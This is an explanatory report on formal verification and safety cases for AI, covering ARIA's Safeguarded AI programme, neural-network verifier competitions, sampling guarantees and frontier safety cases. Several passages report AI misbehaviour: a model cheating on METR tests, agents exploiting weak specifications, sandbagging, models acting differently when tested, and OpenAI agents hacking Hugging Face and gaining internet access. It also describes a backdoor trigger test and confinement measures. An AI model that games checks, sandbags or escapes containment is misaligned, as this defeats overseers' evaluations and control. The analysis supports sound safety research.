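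The immediate target is cybersecurity. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), cites recent evidence that AI is good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Dalrymple also preferred software because feedback is faster. A team can learn within weeks whether a firewall withstands attack, but may wait years to learn whether a grid controller prevents blackouts.

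ARIA offered £20 million and expected to choose three to six teams to build software, plus one to attack it. It has since announced eight projects worth £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. The project on containing agents comes closest to the original purpose, since a proven container would limit what an AI can do without requiring a proof about the AI itself.

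The work runs in eight-week cycles. Teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component, the attackers spend a week trying to break it, and everyone spends the last week studying the results and choosing the next target. The attackers see the code and the proofs throughout. After finishing her proof about VIPER, Cohn had to explain in print what it left out. One of the best features of the new programme is that ARIA pays an independent team to look for such omissions while there is still time to fix them.

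ARIA's results so far do not show whether guaranteed safe AI works. The agency stopped the machine-learning strand before anyone had built a gatekeeper that could be tested in a real industry. It did so for reasons of timing and politics, so the decision is evidence against the original strategy but provides little evidence about the mathematics.

### When AI writes the proof

Human labour has always been the main obstacle to verifying software. The seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

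AI could reduce this cost without anyone having to trust it. A proof-checking kernel (a small program, unrelated to an operating system's kernel) accepts a proof only if every step is valid, whoever or whatever wrote it. As in Milner's LCF, a bad search program cannot get a false theorem accepted, and neither can a language model that hallucinates. ARIA's planned toolkit extends the principle to a database that stores a theorem only if its proof passes the check.

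Results vary widely by programming language. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, in which off-the-shelf language models tried to write programs together with proofs that the programs were correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification; 44% in a version of Rust, a language widely used for secure software; and 27% in Lean, a proof assistant popular with mathematicians. Current models may well do better, but the benchmark supplies the specifications, which somebody has to write in most real projects.

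Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, worked on production code. Their company, Runtime Verification, was checking cryptographic software for the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the cryptocurrency network of that name. The process has three steps:

1. Conventional tools translate the Rust code into Lean.
2. Libraries of formal cryptography, also in Lean, supply the mathematical definitions that the code should match.
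3. Two commercial AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, look for proofs that the code matches the definitions, and Lean's kernel checks what they find.

Klaus and colleagues conclude that AI output cannot compromise the soundness of the proofs. That is true of the third step, but the kernel does not check the other two. If a translation tool mistranslates a line of Rust, the result will be a correct proof about the wrong program. Cohn made this kind of mistake by hand with VIPER. Errors in the cryptographic definitions would also go undetected, because the proof takes those definitions as its standard.

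It is surprisingly easy to write a specification that is too weak. For an encryption program, a natural requirement is that decrypting an encrypted message with the same key gives back the original:

for all keys k and messages m, decrypt(k, encrypt(k, m)) = m

A program that returns each message unchanged satisfies a specification that only requires decryption to recover the original message, and the proof is one line long. An AI agent that writes both the program and the proof has a strong incentive to produce this solution if it is rewarded only for passing the check. To exclude it, the specification has to state that someone without the key learns nothing useful from the encrypted message. That requirement is much harder to formalise because it has to describe what an attacker can see and compute.

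Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. He is right about the kind of cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol, since a program that only contains the answers to the tests cannot be proved correct for all inputs. But the encryption example also covers every case, which shows that proof does not prevent cheating that exploits a poor specification.

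ARIA also points out in its call that a compiler can introduce faults into a correct program, and that a processor can leak secrets through tiny differences in timing. Proofs could in principle extend down to the chip, but many processors have no exact specification, only manuals hundreds of pages long that manufacturers interpret differently. ARIA therefore invites proposals to verify the proof tools as well as the software.

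### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The most serious objection to the original proposal concerns the world model. Engineers have equations for a power grid, and a grid controller acts through a limited number of switches. But nobody has equations that predict what a newly designed protein will do in a human body, or how a nurse will respond to a persuasive message. Biological weapons and mass manipulation are among the harms that people most fear from advanced AI. A proof of safety will not cover these harms if the world model leaves them out, and nobody can tell whether a model that includes them is accurate.

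Proponents reply that a world model does not have to be exact. It can allow for ignorance by using ranges of probabilities and planning for the worst case, as Oxford's robust methods do. In the thesis, Ammann asks the theory teams to combine ordinary probabilities with these ranges. The reply works as long as the range is fairly narrow. In the battery example, suppose engineers can say only that the chance of a surge is between 0.2 and 0.5. At 0.5, any reserve is certain to reach zero eventually, so the gatekeeper would have to refuse every sale. For persuasion, the range would have to be wider still. If the model allows for any message to mislead any reader, it is impossible to prove that sending one is safe.

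Another answer is to avoid such cases. ARIA now justifies its choice of cybersecurity by arguing that "pure cyber", which it defines as sending bits through wires, has a bounded set of possible attacks that people can in principle describe completely. This claim is much more plausible than it would be for biology, because the thing being modelled is itself a formal object. The new target largely avoids the difficulty of modelling the world, although ARIA did not name that difficulty among its reasons for changing direction.

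ARIA's definition of "pure cyber" avoids hard cases by excluding attacks that trick employees or exploit misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical leaks from a chip. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for only 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. A hospital with perfectly verified software could still lose its records if an employee fell for a phishing email.

For science, Ammann proposes a more modest kind of verification that checks whether a model is consistent, because she does not expect anyone to prove that a model of an epidemic is correct. A checker could catch a model that uses one infection rate in its forecasts and another in its estimate of hospital beds. People would still decide what to do. These checks would be useful to epidemiologists, but they would not guarantee that an action is safe.

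### What still needs trust

Even where the world is easy to model, the guarantee depends on people reading the specification properly. The newsletter *March-April 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) reduces what users must trust to the specification and the checker. That is a large improvement on trusting every line an AI writes, but specifications grow with the software. If agents produced 100,000 lines of code with one line of specification for every ten, somebody would have to read 10,000 lines of dense logic and notice what was missing as well as what was wrong.

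Ammann proposes that AI help with the reading, for instance by pointing out hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples. This could save a great deal of time, but it also brings back some of the need for trust that the checker had removed, because a system could hide a flaw by directing its readers' attention elsewhere. Ammann acknowledges that AI's contribution still depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and she lists as an open question whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030. Supporters of the guarantee view therefore need less from alignment research, but they still need it.

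A different weakness is that proofs protect only those who use them. Many programs the internet depends on have only a few human maintainers, and the same newsletter reports that some do not want machine-written code in their projects, even with a proof. They have reason to be careful, since attackers can also submit patches written by AI. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* similarly concludes that better AI would remove many practical barriers to verification, but not all of them. ARIA has tried to allow for this by judging applicants partly on whether they have a credible route to large-scale use, and by promising to introduce them to organisations that might adopt the software.

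A buyer also needs to know that a proof applies to the product they are buying. If a supplier verifies one version of a battery controller and ships the next, the certificate will still pass the check, because the checker examines only the mathematics. Ammann treats matching a proof to a product as an open problem, along with letting outsiders check a proof without seeing the supplier's confidential code. Cryptographers have partial solutions to both, such as digital signatures that tie a certificate to an exact copy of a program. Even a signed certificate cannot show that the town's demand for electricity still behaves as the world model assumes.

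## Can proofs reach networks as large as today's?

ARIA now funds AI systems that write proofs about software, an approach that doesn't require proving anything about the AI's own network. Perhaps such proofs were never possible, and verification researchers stayed away from general-purpose systems because the networks were too large for their tools. An annual competition compares these tools, so there is good evidence of what they can handle.

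### Thirteen tools and 3,373 tasks

In each task of VNN-COMP, the international competition for neural-network verifiers, a tool must prove that a network meets a requirement or find a counterexample within a time limit. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in July 2026, up from eight teams in 2025 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*; Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Tools earned 10 points for a right answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

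The main track had 3,373 tasks in 24 groups, of which these five show the range:

| Group | What the networks do | Parameters | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | classify sentences | 4,000 | 20 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | advise aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 116 seconds |
| ViT | classify small pictures, using a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds |
| TinyImageNet | sort pictures into 200 classes | 3.6 million | 100 seconds |
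| VGG-16 | classify photographs | 138 million | 20 minutes on average |

α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won. It settled 3,164 tasks, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Like several of its rivals, it combines branch and bound with straight-line bounds and runs on a graphics processor. The tools have become much faster. The ACAS Xu tasks originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished, but the organisers now allow less than two minutes for each.

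The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 tasks. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. If AI can write a verifier this good, a shortage of skilled programmers is unlikely to hold the field back for long.

The 94% overstates what the tools can do, because people propose tasks that current tools have some hope of settling. For the ViT group, for example, they kept the transformers shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component with another. The resulting networks classify only about 60% of pictures correctly.

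The tools also make mistakes. The organisers marked 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Tools that claim to have proved a requirement do not yet have to supply a proof that others can check, though the organisers hope to demand one eventually. Until then, a "proved" result in the competition falls short of what guaranteed safe AI would require.

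Britain's one entry in 2026 was Bright, by Max Peeperkorn and Elena Botoeva at the University of Kent. It came seventh overall and fifth by number of tasks settled, with 2,048, a good result for an unfinished tool that handles only ReLU networks and entered 11 of the groups. British research influenced the competition more than this placing suggests. The winning team cites Bunel and colleagues' work for its branch-and-bound method, and Lomuscio at Imperial co-wrote the paper behind the training method for one group of networks. Edoardo Manino at Manchester, one of the organisers, contributed 100 logic puzzles encoded as networks, much as in the NP-completeness proof. He knows the answers in advance, so the puzzles can expose faulty verifiers.

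### How far away are language models?

OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, nearly 1,300 times as many as VGG-16 and more than two million times as many as the transformers in the ViT group. Several leading developers no longer publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders cannot make the same comparison for 2026.

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, the same number as the largest that Oxford's DLV searched in 2016. In ten years, researchers have gone from searching a network of that size for mistakes to attempting proofs about it.

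The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. One group in the competition includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and some of the VGG-16 tasks change a single pixel. Verification takes much less work when the permitted changes leave most of a network's units in the same mode. Language models are hard to verify both because they are large and because their users can type anything.

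The design of language models adds a further difficulty. They are transformers, networks whose attention layers calculate how much each word should draw on every other word. To do this, the layers multiply numbers computed from one word by numbers computed from another. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but in an attention layer both numbers can vary if the proof allows the words to vary.

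If x and y are both between 0 and 1, their product is never more than either of them. If x = 0.9 and y = 0.2, the product is 0.18, so the bound y is close and the bound x is far too high. The leading method always used the same one of these two bounds. Taking the lower of the two would be more accurate, but the number of combinations would double with every product.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, found a way to mix them. The lower of x and y equals x − ReLU(x − y), and ReLU(z) is never less than αz for any α between 0 and 1. It follows that:

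xy ≤ (1 − α)x + αy

Each value of α gives a valid straight-line bound. The program adjusts α separately for each product, the way training adjusts weights, until it completes the final proof or stops without one.

Liu and colleagues tested this on transformers with one to six layers that judge whether a review is favourable, including a small published model called TinyBERT. A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers, and the researchers tried to prove that the verdict stays the same when one word's numbers change by up to a certain distance. Across 1,400 tasks, the new method usually proved this for a larger distance than the old one. The distance was only slightly larger with one layer but up to 3.6 times as large with six, so the new method helps most where bounds had been loosest. The researchers consider the extra computing time acceptable.

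The weakness of this property is that the space around the numbers representing one word may not contain another word. A proof that small changes to the numbers for "good" don't change the network's output applies to "decent" only if somebody checks that the numbers for "decent" are within the range the proof covers.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) deals with a larger model, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It proves bounds on attention in the first two layers when the input changes slightly. In one test with changes of up to 0.001, the new method certified 47.9% of the queries, while CROWN, the method from which the competition winner developed, certified 0.2%. Checking the first layer took about a second per sample in a test of only five samples. The work shows that better bounds can matter more than faster machines, but it covers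 only attention in these early layers, not the text the model produces.

These sizes may soon be out of date. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by members of the NeuralSAT team on verifying large GPT models.

### If computing were free

A language model reads text as fragments from a fixed vocabulary, so there are finitely many prompts of any given length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts that are 100 fragments long. A computer with unlimited processing power could run the model on all of them and examine every answer it might give.

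Such a computer could settle some useful questions. For example, the hospital might require that its model never print the master password for the drug store. A simple program can search each answer for the password, so the only obstacle to a proof is the amount of computation it requires.

Even unlimited computing power would not let us verify that a model never gives dangerous medical advice. A computer could produce the model's answers but could not check them, because nobody has written an exact test for dangerous advice. Most of what alignment researchers fear also lacks an exact test.

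Researchers can already quickly prove a property of a whole language model if the property is narrow enough. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes zkGPT, a program that proves in under 25 seconds that GPT-2 calculated a particular output correctly. A customer could use such a proof to check that a supplier had run the promised model, but not that the output was safe.

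The competition's safeNLP tasks involve a property closer to one worth proving. One of their two data sets concerns people who ask a chatbot whether it is human, a question that European law requires it to answer honestly. The verifier has to prove that a network recognises the question however the person words it. The proposers generated many rewordings of each question, used a language model to turn each rewording into a list of 30 numbers, and found the smallest box that contains the resulting points. A verifier then checks every point in the box.

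The network it checks has only 4,000 parameters. The proof does not cover the much larger language model that produces the 30 numbers, so a rewording that nobody generated could fall outside the box. The approach is still sensible, because a verified filter in front of a chatbot could catch the question and give a fixed answer without anyone having to prove anything about the chatbot.

Size therefore explains why researchers have not proved exact prohibitions, such as the one about the password, for the largest models. But they also had little to do with alignment research on small systems, such as the programs that play CoinRun. The difficulty there was knowing which requirement to check, rather than network size.

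### Guarantees from sampling

An engineer can still run a network that is too large to analyse and draw statistical conclusions from its behaviour. The number of parameters hardly matters, because each run takes the same amount of computation as ordinary use.

One such method is conformal prediction. Suppose the hospital's model predicts when each delivery will arrive, and its largest error on 999 past orders was 12 minutes. If the next order comes from the same source as the others, it is no more likely than any of them to have the largest error. The chance that its error exceeds 12 minutes is therefore at most 1 in 1,000. This bound holds for any network because it does not depend on how the network works.

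Two tools from Vanderbilt University, NNV and n2v, use conformal prediction alongside exact methods. They came fifth and eighth in the 2026 competition, settling 1,991 and 1,677 tasks. NNV's developers say that conformal prediction works better on large networks but gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Another entry, SobolBox, uses sampling and optimisation and settled 559 tasks. Its developer calls any result that a requirement holds "high-confidence but unsound".

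The added assumption is that future inputs resemble the samples, which fails when an attacker deliberately chooses inputs that don't. Photographing traffic lights at random would not have revealed the 11 white pixels that made a network classify a red light as an oven. One group of tasks in the competition contains counterexamples designed to escape the usual searches. A model that behaved well only when it detected a test would also break the assumption, because its behaviour in the samples would differ from its behaviour in use.

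Ruling out rare failures also takes a lot of data. To reduce the limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the hospital would need 999,999 past orders. If a chatbot answered 100 million questions a day, a failure rate of 1 in a million would still mean 100 failures a day.

### Proofs from a network's mechanism

Someone who understands what a network's arithmetic does may find a much shorter proof than a verifier, which usually just processes the arithmetic. With interval bounds, verifying the network from the earlier hand proof took over a billion cases for 30 inputs. But the sum the network calculates for each input, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), is the absolute value of x. This means each pair of units contributes at most 1, so the total is at most 30, and the proof takes 30 short steps.

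Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such explanations inside trained networks. They can use the certificates for GPT-2's attention to check whether an explanation based on one input also holds for similar inputs.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) goes further by turning explanations into programs that an automatic solver can check. At GPT-2 scale, it verifies one behaviour, closing a quotation mark, for a set of prompts declared in advance. The researchers built and calibrated the mechanism they verified, so the proof does not cover the one GPT-2 learned. They also report a counterexample outside the declared prompts.

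This approach assumes that the explanation includes everything that affects the behaviour. In the 30-input example it does, because the formula is the whole network. In GPT-2, other parts of the model also help to close quotation marks, and the researchers froze and measured these parts but did not remove them. The approach is promising because a good explanation can make a proof much shorter, but closing a quotation mark is a far simpler behaviour than refusing to help someone commit a poisoning.

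### Replacing the network by its error rates

An engineer can also replace the network in the proof with a table of how often it is wrong. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) did this in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* for an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Three of the seven researchers, including Radu Calinescu, were at York.

The system's network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers. From a camera image, it estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way the aircraft is pointing. A controller then steers left, steers right or goes straight. The aircraft must stay within eight metres of the line and point within 35 degrees of its direction.

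The researchers ran TaxiNet on 11,108 pictures for which they knew the right answers, and counted its mistakes. For the direction of the aircraft, the results were:

| True direction | Network reports straight | Network reports left | Network reports right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They made a similar table for five bands of distance from the line. They then combined both tables with a simple controller and a crude model of how the aircraft moves, and gave the resulting Markov chain to PRISM.

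The model shows how an accident could happen. An aircraft is on the line and pointing straight, but the network classifies it as pointing left, so the controller turns it right. If the network classifies it as pointing left again, the controller may turn it further right, past the limit. Using the published probabilities, the chance of an unnecessary right turn is about 27% at the first step and, if that happens, about 3.7% at the next, so the chance that the aircraft turns too far right within two steps is about 1%. Pilots would not accept that risk, and developers can use the calculation to decide which mistakes to reduce first.

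The researchers also added a runtime check that looks for patterns of activity in the network that are associated with large errors. It rejected 17.9% of the pictures, and the system took a new one each time. Accuracy on direction rose from 70% to 76%. With the new error rates, the chance of the same two wrong turns falls to about 0.4%.

PRISM took less than a tenth of a second to analyse 30 steps, and would take no longer if TaxiNet were a thousand times larger. Allowing for uncertainty in the measured rates was much harder. A tool that calculates confidence intervals could not handle a model of more than four steps in two hours, even after the researchers left out mistakes that never appeared in the data. Leaving them out matters because they could still happen. The table has zero cases of one such mistake in 2,101 pictures, so an engineer can be 95% confident only that its rate is below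 about 0.14%.

Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their main assumption is that the pictures are independent and represent those the aircraft will see. The model also treats the network's errors at successive steps as independent. But errors can persist from one step to the next, as they did with BERT 2's sensors. If a shadow on the taxiway causes both wrong reports, the true risk could be well above 1%.

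The method suits TaxiNet because the researchers group the network's outputs into a few bands. It would also suit a language model that sorts referral letters into 12 categories, though it would need a table of 144 entries. It does not suit the same model when it writes replies, because nobody can list every possible reply or say which ones count as mistakes.

### What would settle the question of size

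A convincing result would be a proof about a language model that people already use, with billions of parameters and every layer intact. For example, researchers might prove that an assistant that reads a hospital's post never issues the command to erase patient records, whatever a letter of up to 500 words says. The proof would have to cover all such letters, including those written by attackers, and every step the model takes to produce its response. It would also need a certificate that an independent program can check, and be practical for the developer to repeat after each update.

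The researchers should also train a copy of the model to obey a secret phrase, then erase the records. If their method is as good as they claim, it will fail to prove the copy safe and will produce a letter containing the phrase.

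## Can safety cases be made for frontier models?

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, are already on sale, although nobody has published a proof that they are safe. A developer that wants to justify releasing one has to argue from tests, safeguards and expert opinion, as safety-case engineers have long done for machines too complicated to prove safe. If their method also works for frontier models, the lack of a complete specification was never a good reason for the two fields to ignore each other.

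### How the idea reached AI developers

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire. Offshore oil, the railways and high-rise housing adopted them after their own disasters, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. Researchers proposed safety cases for frontier AI before any comparable disaster.

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four types. For a model that someone might use to attack a hospital's computers, they would be:

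- inability: the model could not give serious help, even with no safeguards
- control: it could help, but safeguards prevent it
- trustworthiness: it could help, but it reliably refuses
- deference: a credible AI adviser judges the model safe

"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" rates sixteen example arguments by how soon a developer could use them, how much confidence they could give, and how well they would work for very powerful systems. No argument earned full marks on all three.

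The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body later renamed the AI Security Institute, began researching safety cases the same year. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, described how a company might use a safety case. The developer writes the case, an independent reviewer looks for flaws, and a board or regulator decides. Everyone assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety policies.

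### Arguing that a model cannot help an attacker

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) developed an inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Four of the seven authors were at the institute. Their structure draws partly on safety-case templates for autonomous vehicles that Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer at City, University of London, wrote with others. They chose inability because it is the simplest argument and developers were already relying on it, often without saying so, when they released models that had done badly in tests of dangerous skills.

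The main claims run from the general to the specific:

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | It adds none through familiar kinds of attack and none through new kinds |
| It does not help with familiar attacks | It cannot help in the easiest harmful scenarios, so it is unlikely to help in harder ones |
| It cannot make a technical novice as good as an apprentice at attacking critical infrastructure | Novices who use it still score below apprentices on security puzzles |
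| The puzzles and pass marks are realistic | Expert opinion, and experiments with people at each level of skill |
| The scores are accurate | Independent reviews of the results |
| The testers got the best out of the model | They kept trying new prompts, tools and extra training until the gains dried up |

Each puzzle hides a string of characters in a computer system, and the solver has to find a weakness in the system to reach it. Suppose that out of 100 puzzles, novices working alone solve 10, apprentices solve 40, and novices with the model solve 25. The model has helped, but it has not raised novices to the level of apprentices, so the claim stands. Testers may also let the model work by itself as an agent, because a skilled attacker could build an agent that does better than a person chatting with the model.

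One weak point is the assumption that a model that can't help with easy attacks can't help with hard ones. A person who can't do the easy exercises in a textbook usually can't do the hard ones, but AI models have much more uneven abilities. A model might be little use to a novice and still let an expert attack a thousand hospitals instead of ten. Goemans and colleagues say future versions should cover the scale and frequency of attacks, among other things.

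The puzzles may also be a poor guide to real attacks. Volunteers in an experiment have less time and motivation than criminals, and skills that look harmless on separate puzzles may be dangerous in combination. A company that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose puzzles the model is bad at.

The claim about new kinds of attack has the least support. Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the developer offers plans to watch for new attacks, revise the safety case and switch the model off in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues object that the template gives no argument linking this evidence to the claim. They are right, and it is hard to see what the argument could be, because being able to respond to an attack does not show that the system can withstand one. Goemans and colleagues themselves point out that harm could come faster than the response, and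 that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought existing models were very unlikely to be able to do this. Their precaution is to train the model further on worked solutions, which should bring out an ability it was hiding. This can fail if the worked solutions are poor, or if the model solves the puzzles differently from the examples. Their assessment of the models also needs updating, because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests. The cheating raised its scores, but a model that can work out how a test operates could also lower them.

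Even an accurate result goes out of date, because after release people find better prompts and connect the model to new tools, which can greatly raise its scores. In the puzzle example, an improvement of 15 points would bring novices up to the apprentices' level. Buhl and colleagues suggest allowing in advance for a year of such improvements, and writing a new safety case when the allowance runs out. The new safety case would come too late for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

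The inability argument no longer works for the strongest models when the risk is cyberattacks. Anthropic models have found flaws in Firefox and OpenBSD, and nobody could plausibly argue that those models would be no help to an attacker. Developers of such models now have to argue that their safeguards work or that the model is trustworthy. Both are harder to show than inability, because they depend on how the model and its users will behave as well as on what the model can do.

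### What the York engineers would add

Habli and colleagues propose the BIG argument, short for "balanced, integrated and grounded", which combines several arguments in one safety case. An ethical argument weighs safety against benefits, fairness and people's control over their own lives, and covers who gains and who bears the risk. A system argument covers everything around the AI, such as staff, monitors and backup equipment. The arguments beneath these concern the AI models themselves. Engineers use AMLAS for single-purpose models. For general-purpose models, they use a version of Clymer and colleagues' scheme that adds definitions of terms such as "unacceptable outcomes".

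The researchers' example of a program that recommends treatment for sepsis shows why they care so much about context. Doctors treat sepsis partly with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and a sudden change of dose can cause serious harm. The program recommended a large, sudden change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for the clinicians who had treated the same patients. After the researchers added a penalty for such changes during training and adjusted the program's inputs, the figure fell to 8%, still more than double the clinicians' rate. However, an engineer can trace the penalty to a specific harm to patients. A general test of medical knowledge would probably not have revealed the problem.

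Feakins and colleagues, also at York, complain that most frontier safety cases begin when the model is finished. An aircraft maker tests engines against bird strikes, but it bases its safety case mainly on decisions engineers made throughout the design. An AI developer could likewise describe what it left out of the training data, why it chose one design over another, and what it will do until it retires the model.

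They also want a proper analysis of hazards. Clymer and colleagues count only catastrophes, which they define as billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much harm. Any harm from the hospital's language model, which logged deliveries too early, would fall far below that threshold.

Once a developer has reduced the risks, somebody has to decide whether to accept what remains. British regulators use the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that a company must keep reducing a risk until doing more would cost grossly more than it is worth. Feakins and colleagues suggest that this principle could help with even a tiny chance of human extinction, for which the severity appears to be infinite. But if the harm is infinite, no precaution costs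 too much, so the company could never justify a release under this principle, and somebody would still have to set a limit.

The two fields are less divided over whether that limit should be a number. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative one: the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more must be below 1 in 10 million. Goemans and colleagues avoid a number because they think that nobody can yet measure the risk well enough and that a precise limit would suggest a rigour the tests lack. The York engineers accept qualitative arguments too, and expect many of their own field's quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI.

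The frontier researchers do not reject independent assessment either, and Buhl and colleagues include it in their process. But Habli and colleagues observed in 2025 that the new argument patterns had not yet received any independent scrutiny.

### A model with no single context

The developer of a general-purpose model can't list every use that a safety case would need to cover. Buhl and colleagues reply that the safety case can treat open-ended use as its context, as long as the developer specifies who has access and which safeguards are in place. That is enough for an inability argument, because a model that cannot help to build a weapon cannot do so in any setting, but it doesn't address the sepsis hazard, which an engineer would find only by looking at how doctors treat sepsis.

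Habli and colleagues partly accept the reply. They agree that some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining oversight, are a concern wherever people use the model. They want developers to show with high confidence that a model does not do these things, then have someone assess the other risks once people know how it will be used.

The developer of a frontier model and a hospital using it could sensibly divide the safety argument between them. The developer would argue that the model will not help with weapons or evade its overseers. The hospital would argue that it can safely use the model to sort referral letters, with a clerk checking the urgent ones. The hospital would need information from the developer, including notice of any change to the model.

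The developer and the hospital would both miss some harms. If a chatbot slightly worsens the judgement of millions of people by flattering them, no single event meets the developer's definition of catastrophe, and no hospital sees enough of the effect to notice it. A regulator could collect evidence from many users, as the British government plans to do for self-driving cars, but somebody would have to give it that job.

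### How doubts add up

Bloomfield and John Rushby, of the American institute SRI International, developed a method called Assurance 2.0 for judging how much confidence a safety case deserves. Assessors first check that the conclusion would follow if every claim were true. They then search for defeaters and try to resolve each one. They can also express the remaining doubt about each claim as a probability and combine the probabilities.

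Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied this to a fragment of the cyber template with seven components, all of which have to hold. If assessors are 95% confident in each, the doubts of 5% add up to as much as 35%, so they can count on only 65% confidence in the conclusion. If the doubts are independent, they can multiply instead:

0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

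Being 95% confident in the conclusion leaves 5% of doubt to divide among seven components, or about 0.7% each, so each component needs about 99.3% confidence. Multiplying the seven confidence levels, rather than adding the doubts, gives almost the same figure. Few experts could honestly claim to be 99.3% sure that a set of puzzles predicts what criminals will do with a model. A full safety case might have 70 such components, which would raise the requirement to about 99.93% for each.

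Several separate arguments for the same claim can strengthen a safety case. If two independent arguments each deserve 90% confidence, the chance that both fail is 1%, so confidence in the claim rises to 99%. But suppose both assume that the model behaves the same in tests as in use, and there is a 5% chance that it doesn't. If it doesn't, both arguments fail, so confidence can't rise above 95%, even with more arguments that make the same assumption.

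These figures matter even more when the risk limit is very low. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that its model meets Buhl and colleagues' limit of 1 in 10 million a year. If the argument is wrong, the true risk might be 1 in 1,000. The 5% doubt then contributes a risk of 0.05 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times the limit. A strict limit gives little protection unless confidence is also very high. Barrett and colleagues consider it an open question whether any practical method can provide enough confidence for the most serious harms.

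They also tried using language models in place of a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but a repeatable estimate can still be wrong, especially if the models share a blind spot. They found numbers hard to justify but thought that trying to produce them improved the safety case. They recommended that people outside the company look for flaws in the safety case.

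Some alignment researchers doubt that making safety cases is worth the trouble. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, worries about its effect on researchers' thinking and would rather they concentrated on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risks throughout development. The seven-component example partly supports this view, because it shows researchers which doubts they most need to reduce.

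### OpenAI's safety cases in 2026

OpenAI turned to safety cases after its systems failed to contain its own models. In July 2026, its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, a research model briefly gained limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. Later that month, it published a proposal to make a safety case before training a new model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure the proposal would be enough but thought it would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

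OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use and another before public release. The assessment now begins during training, which answers one of York's complaints. At that stage OpenAI does not fully trust the model's alignment, so it relies heavily on confinement and monitoring. It trains frontier models with no live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

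Verification researchers could help support the claim that a model is confined, for example by proving properties of the software that blocks its internet access.

Less reassuringly, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, three weeks before METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported finding several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system (Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). A regulator with the power to license training could have required the outside review before training resumed.

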